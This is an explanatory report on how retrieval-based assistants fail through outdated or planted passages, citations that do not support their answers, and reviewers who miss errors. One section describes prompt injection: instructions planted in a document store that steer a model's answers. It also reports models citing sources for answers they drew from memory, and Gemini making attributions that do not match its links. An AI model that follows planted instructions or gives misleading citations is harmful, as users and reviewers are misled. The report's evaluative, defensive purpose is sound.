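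The check wrongly discards answers mostly because the models' memory is poor. When Setiawan gave one model's passage check the true answer instead of the remembered one, wrongly discarded answers fell from 30.5 to 1.1 percent with supporting evidence. With degraded evidence they remained at 58.3 percent, perhaps because the checker mistook related passages for contradictions. The check also fails when memory and passage share an error, because it then finds no disagreement. At the insurer, the check would mostly have no effect because the assistant has no memory of the 2026 limit. The answer from the passages would stand whether it was right or wrong.

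### Stronger models and the open web

Wang and colleagues used only small and mid-sized models and turned off extended reasoning where it was available. Setiawan's models were even smaller. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 in *RAGStress* suggest that a stronger model can resist false passages better. *SealQA* tests leading models on questions for which an ordinary web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages.

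Six researchers spent more than eight months on its 254 questions. The hardest 111, called Seal-0, are those that GPT-4.1 and several other models of the time failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. Low scores are therefore part of the design, and the useful comparisons are between models or conditions.

Search raised GPT-5's score on Seal-0 from 15.3 to 43.2 percent. But DeepSeek-R1's score on all 254 questions fell from 22.4 to 11.0 percent when Pham and colleagues pasted search results into its prompt. Its score fell from 35.6 to 14.8 percent on questions whose answers had last changed before 2024, and rose from zero to 5.4 percent on questions about 2025. The results supplied a few facts the model could not have known, but also led it to answer wrongly many questions it could otherwise get right. Pham and colleagues suggest that training a model to run its own searches works better than pasting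 in results, which is what many document assistants still do.

More reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7, 17.1 and 14.4 percent on Seal-0 at low, medium and high effort, although the last two scores differ by only three questions. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives misleading material more chances to affect the answer. GPT-4.1 also made errors without misleading pages, answering correctly 48.0 percent of the time when given only the pages that contained or implied the answer.

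Scores on Seal-0 have since risen. *Argus* (2026) reports 50.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its own system, in which one model directs several searching agents and records which evidence supports or contradicts each claim, scored 56.2 percent. LLM Stats, a website that collects results, lists 57.4 percent for Kimi K2.5. Better search habits can also raise scores. In *EvoSkill* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 26.6 to 38.7 percent with added routines, one of which made it check several sources before answering. Seal-0 has 111 questions, so a gap of six points is about seven questions, and the questions have been public since 2025. The scores show that stronger models and more careful searching help, but they don't measure how often a current model would follow an outdated page in a company's own files.

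### Text that somebody planted

Someone may also plant text in the documents, either a false statement or an instruction to the model. A planted false statement works like any other false passage. Even Fasolino's small model, told to rely strictly on its documents, lost 35.7 percent of its right answers after a change to one of three passages and 72.0 percent after changes to all three.

An instruction hidden in a document, known as prompt injection, can influence a model because the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages all enter as one sequence of tokens. No fixed boundary stops the model from following a sentence in a document as an instruction. Anyone who can edit the document store can therefore influence the answers without access to the model or the system prompt.

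Official bodies and model suppliers do not expect to eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that it "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove. The agency contrasted it with a well-known attack on databases, which developers can prevent by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation because "there is only ever 'next token'", the agency wrote in a passage quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Later that month, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

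The NCSC advises organisations to manage the risk through how they design, build and run a system. It warns particularly about models that can use other software, because an attacker who misleads the model may also gain use of that software. An assistant that only answers questions can do less damage than one that can also approve a claim.

### Keeping the wrong text out, or making it visible

The most direct remedy is to control what enters the document store. The insurer could limit who may edit it, record every change, give each document an owner and exclude the staff wiki from the search. The gap between the correct and mixed columns in *RAGStress* gives some idea of the benefit. It is 4.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, though few companies' files are as bad as that mixed store. Controlling what enters the store is also the only measure here that deals with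 a false passage when the search returns nothing to contradict it.

Old text cannot always be deleted. The 2024 edition still applies to some of the insurer's customers, so it has to stay in the store with a label. The label on each passage could include the policy name, the edition, the clause number and the range of joining dates it covers. Otherwise the assistant may receive two sentences about empty homes, one with 30 days and one with 60, and have no way to tell which applies.

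The Nebraska item shows how much a date can matter, because its false and out-of-scope passages give the same wrong wage and differ only in the year. When shown with the gold passage, false passages misled the models 21.0 percent of the time on average, and out-of-scope passages 0.9 percent. Unlike a false passage, an unlabelled 2024 clause does not claim to be the 2026 rule, but it conflicts with the 2026 clause in much the same way. Labelling the clause with its edition could resolve the apparent contradiction.

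A label in the text helps only if the model reads and applies it, and the models in *MISLEADQA* often failed to do so when they received only the out-of-scope passage. Filtering the search by edition is safer because the model never receives the 2024 clause. The filter would hide the right clause if its label were wrong, but the models in GRAB-RAG handled missing evidence far better than misleading evidence.

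When two sources may both apply, the developers could put the official policy before less authoritative documents. The order effect reported in *MISLEADQA* supports this, but only for smaller models and one prompt layout, so the insurer would have to test it on its own system.

The assistant can also show a conflict to the user instead of resolving it. It might tell the claims handler that the 2026 edition has a 30-day limit and the 2024 edition a 60-day limit, and ask which edition the customer holds. This suits models' abilities, since earlier studies reviewed by Pham and colleagues found that they can detect conflicts between sources but struggle to resolve them. But they seldom report a conflict unprompted. When Wang and colleagues supplied the gold and false passages together, the models chose "Insufficient information" only 1.7 percent of the time. That rose to 44.5 percent when they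 were told to abstain if applicable passages conflicted. The insurer could make the assistant report conflicts more reliably by having software check whether the retrieved passages come from different editions.

People do not always resolve such conflicts well either. Pham and colleagues gave five researchers 50 of their questions, each with one page that contained the right answer and four that were misleading or in conflict with it. The researchers answered 50.4 percent correctly on average, and the best of them answered 72.0 percent correctly. A claims handler has an easier task, because the two clauses are labelled and the customer's start date is on file. But the handler sees a conflict only if the search returns both sources. If it returns only the wiki page, the answer contains one figure and a citation, with no sign that the policy gives a different figure.

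## Citations that do not support the answer

When the search returns only the outdated wiki page, the assistant's citation is at least accurate, because the page does give a limit of 60 days. But many citations point to sources that do not contain the assistant's statement at all, which the claims handler can see by opening them.

### How a citation gets attached

In a common design, the software numbers the retrieved passages, and the system prompt tells the model to put a passage number after each claim. The model generates that number like any other token, and the software turns it into a link. No part of this process records which passage, if any, led the model to its answer.

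*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two other designs. In one, the model answers without documents, and the software then searches for passages that fit the answer. In the other, the model is given retrieved passages and answers without citations, and a second search adds the sources. Because both designs add sources after the answer is written, the citations can't show where the answer came from. Suppose the insurer used the first design and the assistant wrongly guessed a 60-day limit. A search for text about limits on empty homes would probably return clause 14 of the 2026 edition as the closest match, and the software would cite that clause for the 60-day figure.

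Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful. They call this post-rationalization. Other researchers use "faithful" to mean only that the source supports the statement.

Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model trained for retrieval, cites documents to support answers that came from its memory. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if the document was random, and 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract describes this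 as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model often cites a document because it contains the right words, but does not show that the answers came from memory.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar shortcut in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values changed the model's tendency to start a citation. For a question about the capital of Uganda, much of this tendency depended on whether the name "Uganda" also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than they had expected. Citing and answering may therefore be partly separate processes, at least in this small model with one-sentence documents.

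### Answers from memory with a source attached

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory despite having retrieved passages. They looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They then replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original.

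Six small models answered from memory, rather than from the passages they were given, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the time. Within one family of models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3 percent at 14 billion. The four largest models attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory, about as often as to their answers from the passages, so a citation was almost no help in telling where an answer came from. For Llama 3.1 8B, 15.7 percent of all answers came from memory, as did about 15 percent of the answers with a citation.

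The rates depend on how far the researchers changed the date. One model answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when they changed it by two to five years, and 16.3 percent of the time when they changed it by more than a century. The lower figure is the better guide for the insurer because its limits change by plausible amounts.

An unfaithful citation does little harm if the model's memory matches the cited passage, because the handler who opens clause 14 still finds the right limit. It is more dangerous when the document has changed since the model was trained. If the 2024 edition was on the public web when the supplier collected the training text, the assistant could write "60 days" from memory and cite the 2026 clause, where the limit is 30.

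The usual kind of automated support check did not catch that error in this test. Abbas and colleagues used small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. These did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory, even though the edited passages contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a source that agrees with it. That may happen in ordinary use, but here the edits had removed the old value from every passage. It seems more likely that the checking models missed a changed date, which a stronger checker might detect.

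Much larger models can also give good answers with poor citations. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, GPT-5.5 generally had the best official answer scores. But it scored only 0.417 on an automated measure of whether the cited documents supported its answers, while a pipeline designed to correct citations scored 0.758. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.5 had answered mostly from memory, though a low score could also mean that it used one document and cited another.

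### Four faults

A citation can fail in ways that take very different amounts of work to discover.

| Fault | Example at the insurer | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The assistant cites clause 41 of a policy with 30 clauses | A program that looks up the clause |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | It gives a 60-day limit and cites the 2026 clause, which says 30 | Reading the clause |
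| The answer is correct but the source is inadequate | It gives the right limit and cites a guide to claim forms | Reading the guide, although the answer itself looks fine |
| The source supports the claim but does not apply | It gives a 60-day limit and cites the 2024 edition | Reading the clause and knowing when the customer's policy began |

Retrieval largely prevents a model from citing invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a system that retrieves only from a fixed collection cannot link to an invented web address. The paper reviews an earlier evaluation in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40 to 70 percent of the time. A model that uses retrieval can still attribute an invented clause or paragraph to a real document.

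Tests differ in which of the other faults they measure. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) separately scores whether a model cites the right document, whether it copies the right passage exactly and whether that passage supports the claim. None of these scores covers the last fault in the table, which is citing a source that does not suit the question. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) argues that most citation research has the same gap because it only compares the answer with the source.

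A citation can also be in the wrong place. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer cited three documents for the book's title and none for "three months", the only fact the user asked for. A developer who only counted citations would have rated this answer highly.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers need citations more than most users do, and companies sold them retrieval products by promising reliable citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered their 202 questions on March 22, 2024, before running any of them, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. They finished testing in late May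 2024.

Eighty of the questions were general legal research, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand, counting it as correct if it was factually accurate and relevant. A correct response was grounded if its key claims cited valid and applicable legal sources, ungrounded if they had no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source did not support them or did not apply. This is stricter than the usual sense of "grounded", since citing a real case from the wrong jurisdiction does not count.

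Magesh and colleagues defined a hallucination as a response that was incorrect or misgrounded. An answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it would count as a hallucination if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The published rates therefore include both wrong answers and correct answers whose citations did not support them, not citation errors alone.

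Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, grounded answers to 65 percent of the questions, Westlaw to 42 percent and Ask Practical Law AI to 19 percent. Ask Practical Law AI searched a narrower collection of in-house articles. It responded to 62 percent of the questions with a refusal or an uncited answer, which partly explains its low hallucination rate. Among responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two products.

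GPT-4 answered the same questions without any documents and hallucinated more often than all three products. But when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its hallucination rate. Length explains part of Westlaw's result, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so contained more claims that could be wrong.

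Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Westlaw credited the US Supreme Court with a rule about loan collateral when the court had held the opposite. In an answer about abortion, Lexis+ AI applied a legal standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it cited was still valid but described the old standard.

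LexisNexis promised that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, which was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even if the case was irrelevant.

Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), but it did not publish those tests. LLRX also advises caution because of the study's age. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers tested the first, and its Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in 2025. The rates describe products from spring 2024 and should not be used to judge current ones.

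The newer evidence is more limited. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations attributed to real authorities in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. A single brief shows that the fault can still occur, but not how often. Fan and colleagues gave hard legal questions to two newer general-purpose models with web search, not to legal products. About a third of the claims in the answers had sources that were missing, misdescribed or unsupportive.

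### Google's AI Overviews

A more recent test covers a product that far more people use. Google places an AI-written summary with links, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026 at the request of The New York Times. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent, according to the newspaper's article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

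Oumi used other models as judges because people could not have checked so many answers by hand. According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), GPT-5 compared the requested fact in each overview with a reference answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then compared every claim in the overview with the pieces of text that Google's links pointed to. An overview could therefore give the correct answer but fail the second check because the linked text did not support an extra detail.

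Oumi could check support for 1,609 of the February overviews, which contained about three claims each. The sources supported 67 percent of the claims. Of the overviews, 39 percent were correct and fully supported, and 52 percent were correct but had at least one unsupported claim. This means 57 percent of the correct overviews had an unsupported claim, close to the newspaper's figure of 56 percent.

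The rise since October is less certain because it is based on far fewer than 4,326 searches. In Webb's account, the figures of 37 and 56 percent are shares of all answers to the 158 questions that produced usable overviews in both rounds. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42 and 60 percent. An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance.

The level may also be too high. Oumi assumed that Google's model had used only the linked pieces of text, so a claim would count as unsupported even when a reader could find the evidence elsewhere on the same page. The judges could be wrong too. Webb reports that people checked HallOumi++ on 25 accurate overviews and found few errors, but the sample is small and comes from a company with a product to promote.

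Google said the study had "serious holes" because its questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that contains some wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version that Google made are within about three points of their scores on the original. Wrong reference answers would distort the accuracy figures but not the support figures, since HallOumi++ compared the overviews with their sources. The objection about ordinary searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA's designers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes them harder than most.

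Links can fail to support an answer in different ways. An overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Of its three links, one gave no date, one was inexact and one gave both years, so a reader would have had to start a new search to settle the date. In response to a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, Google said there was no record of his induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's own list, which includes him. A reader who opened that link could have corrected the answer at once.

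### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of 2,709 responses. The EBU and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and journalists rated the responses. The problems included claims missing from the cited source, responses with no source and unverifiable attributions.

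Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its responses, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18 percent. Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42 percent of its responses. In 54 percent, it made incorrect or unverifiable attributions, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that did not include CBC.

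The questions may have encouraged this, because each began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini complied only in how it worded its answers. The insurer's system prompt similarly tells the assistant to name the edition and clause, and an assistant can do that by writing a plausible edition and clause, whatever the source of its answer.

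The other assistants had milder versions of the same problems. ChatGPT and Copilot, like Gemini, sometimes produced links to pages that did not exist. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

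The BBC had run a smaller round earlier, and the share of responses in the BBC's data with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 percent in that round to 37 percent in the later one. Gizmodo reports that Copilot's sourcing improved most and Gemini's did not improve. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still relied on the October 2025 figures in July 2026, so those figures may not reflect the assistants' current versions well.

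### What a citation is worth to a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer needs one minute to read a cited clause and eight minutes to find the right clause without help. If a share s of the citations support their answers, and the reviewer searches from scratch whenever one does not, the average time per answer is

1 + (1 − s) · 8 minutes

With s = 0.95 this is 1.4 minutes. In the newspaper's February figures, 44% of correct AI Overviews were fully supported by their links, and with s = 0.44 the time is about 5.5 minutes. If the reviewer reads every citation, even poor citations would save time, as long as more than one in eight supported its answer.

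Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). A second survey article by Reeves, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), reports that users' trust in an answer depends on the news organisations it names. Someone who trusts an answer because it names the BBC, without opening the link, is relying on the attribution, which is the part of the answer that Gemini most often got wrong.

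The insurer's reviewers are paid to check answers, but they too are tempted to skip reading the clause when an answer cites a real one. Suppose 500 of the week's 10,000 answers are wrong and 450 of those cite a clause that exists. A reviewer who only confirms that the clause exists would approve all 450. The insurer could make reading easier by showing the clause's full text beside the answer, along with the edition and the date the customer's policy began. Software can confirm that any quotation matches the clause word for word, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the clause supports the answer and applies to this customer.

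## What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer can open every cited clause and still approve a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer has unlimited time to check the assistant's reply to the claims handler, which gives a 60-day limit and cites clause 14 of the 2024 edition. To stop this answer if it is wrong, she has to notice that something may be wrong, find evidence from outside the assistant, judge whether that evidence contradicts the answer, and then reject or correct the answer. If she succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, she catches only about 66 percent of wrong answers (0.9⁴).

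Fluent text makes problems harder to notice. A colleague who is unsure of a rule often hesitates or writes vaguely, but the assistant gives no such sign. Okumura (2026) argues in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible, and that readers with no checking procedure have little else to judge it by. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

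Models' answers also contain fewer caveats when people ask for practical help. Okumura gave four leading models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models' answers mentioned this limit at least 91.7 percent of the time when Okumura asked for academic scrutiny, but at most 18.3 percent of the time when Okumura asked for practical advice. Staff who use an assistant usually want practical advice, so they and their reviewers may see few caveats.

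Finding independent evidence can take as long as answering the question without help. To check the 60-day limit properly, the reviewer has to look up when the customer's policy began, find the right edition and read the clause, just as a claims handler without an assistant would. Doctors have a similar problem with software that drafts replies to patients' messages. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes a study of such drafts that drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. Timothy Burdick, one of the researchers, says in *Writing patient messages with AI* (Today's Hospitalist) that editing 75 percent of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing a reply from scratch.

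Measured time savings from AI-drafted replies are small. Researchers at New York University found that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, or 7 percent, though reviewing and editing them might offset the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

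### Commission, omission and attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she accepts a wrong output, such as the 60-day limit. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem, such as an exclusion missing from the answer, because the system did not flag it.

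Omissions are often harder for reviewers to catch than errors in the text. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, explains that a clinician has to notice what is absent instead of correcting what is present. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding a system's doubtful output reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led people to miss more real problems (false negatives). This may be because people take missing output to mean that nothing is wrong.

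The standard explanation of these errors comes from research on older forms of automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency (insufficient monitoring of an automated system). People become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. They argue that automation bias also depends on attention, because people who have a machine's recommendation attend less to other evidence. The insurer's reviewer might fail to take in the customer's start date on her screen because the assistant has already supplied an answer and a clause.

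Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A reviewer with only one answer to check has few competing tasks, so she should be less prone to complacency, but automation bias can still affect her.

### An experiment with 2,784 people

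The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates automation bias with a randomised experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored participants on the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. The evidence was always on the same screen, so participants did not have to search for it.

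| Error in the suggestion | Similar error at the insurer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A misprinted figure | The clause says 30 days and the answer says 80 | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | The answer gives the limit for a different policy in the same table | About 77% |
| A figure that breaks one of the definition rules | The answer adds up separate absences, although the policy counts only days in a row | 31% |

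Participants caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers, but fewer than a third of those that required understanding a rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Automation bias may not be the main reason for the low figure. For one table, the AI's suggestion was correct, but participants could confirm it only if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21 percent accepted the suggestion. People who simply trusted the AI would have accepted it, so the errors on this table probably came from a lack of knowledge. Every participant received suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much the AI label changed people's judgment.

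Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only that they corrected fewer errors. They also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the other participants. A statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference in accuracy. Still, the extra work made people less willing to act on a suspicion, the last of the reviewer's four steps.

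Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey missed more errors. Sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much more time. In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, then gave a final answer. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

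Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying the model's original answers. Where the original answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (38 percent) ended up with the right one, fewer than would be expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of these 72 cases, the chatbot's replies had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had got the chatbot to contradict itself, combined its replies to several questions, or both.

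The second experiment is closer to a well-resourced review. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without other AI tools. GPT-4 was again right three times out of four, and the freelancers got 73 to 74 percent right, no better than if they had copied its answers. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any model's answer and got 73 percent right. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers, but two others did very badly, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

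Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. The insurer's reviewer could easily do the same as she confirms that clause 14 exists, that it deals with empty homes and that the 2024 edition sets a 60-day limit. Each confirmation makes the answer look more reliable, but none shows whether the 2024 edition applies.

The questions were deliberately outside most participants' knowledge, whereas a claims specialist knows much more about home insurance than they did about Lojban. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the participants had probably contributed facts the model lacked. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, but the insurer's reviewers keep some of it if they can open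 a customer's file and the assistant cannot.

### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Professionals can also follow wrong advice in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

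Physicians given the altered recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the altered recommendations did no harm in the three cases without errors, the adjusted gap in the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

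*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment, in which 223 healthcare professionals made simulated diagnoses with and without AI recommendations. Correct recommendations helped a great deal, but wrong ones reduced accuracy below the level participants reached on their own.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5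 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and the setting was artificial, so the figures probably differ from those in a working clinic.

### Experts in more realistic settings

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of people who analysed data with AI help and found many contradictions. Many of the studies report automation bias, but others found little or none, and they disagree about whether experts show it in their own field. Experts can often decide from the raw data alone, so they depend less on the machine's explanation of a recommendation.

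In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue image was above or below 25 percent, first on their own and then after seeing advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. The rate must have been higher among assessments with wrong advice, because the 560 include many in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not change the 7 percent figure, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The advice corrected a mistaken judgment in only 29 assessments, so at this threshold it did slightly more harm than good.

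*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for automation bias in a trial with real patients. Some specialists received material that a chatbot had prepared with the patient before the appointment. A program did hardly better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of colleagues who had not received the material. The specialists were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. The analysis did not measure how often they would have caught a wrong statement.

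Some reviewers catch most errors. *For the record* reports that when clinicians reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, the rate of clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A misheard word is probably easy for the speaker to spot because they know what they meant to say. In a simulation with AI-written notes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note.

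This evidence suggests that experts do best when they can compare the output with their own judgment or memory. An experienced claims specialist with the customer's file open is well placed to catch the wrong edition. A new employee who sees only the assistant's answer and the clause it cites is closer to the participants who had to judge sentences in Lojban.

### Rare errors

Wrong output was common in most of these experiments. It made up half of the altered group's recommendations in the Pakistani trial, 30 percent of the later suggestions about mammograms and a quarter of the answers that Recchia and colleagues used. A good assistant makes far fewer errors, and research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss rare things.

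Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In images that imitated baggage X-rays, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The effect can be much stronger for extremely rare items. In a game with 78 kinds of forbidden object, players spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

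*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) explains that searchers seem to change in two ways when targets are rare. They need stronger evidence before they report a target, and they stop looking sooner when they have not found one. They have little voluntary control over these changes. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in Scientific American, estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. But some misses in the laboratory are hasty responses, and searchers caught many of these when they had a chance to correct their previous response.

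A better model could therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose reviewers examine all of the insurer's 10,000 weekly answers, of which 500 are wrong, and catch 80 percent of the errors, or 400, and miss 100. If a new model makes only 50 errors and reviewers catch half of them, they catch 25 and miss 25. The new model is still an improvement, because staff receive 25 wrong answers a week instead of 100. But reviewers now read 400 answers for every error they catch, compared with 25 under the old model, and each error the model makes is more likely to reach a claims handler.

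The detection rate can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to catch. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82 percent of misprinted figures and 31 percent of errors that broke a rule. If an assistant made equal numbers of both, reviewers with those rates would catch about 57 percent of its errors. If the next model stopped misprinting figures, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, would catch 31 percent.

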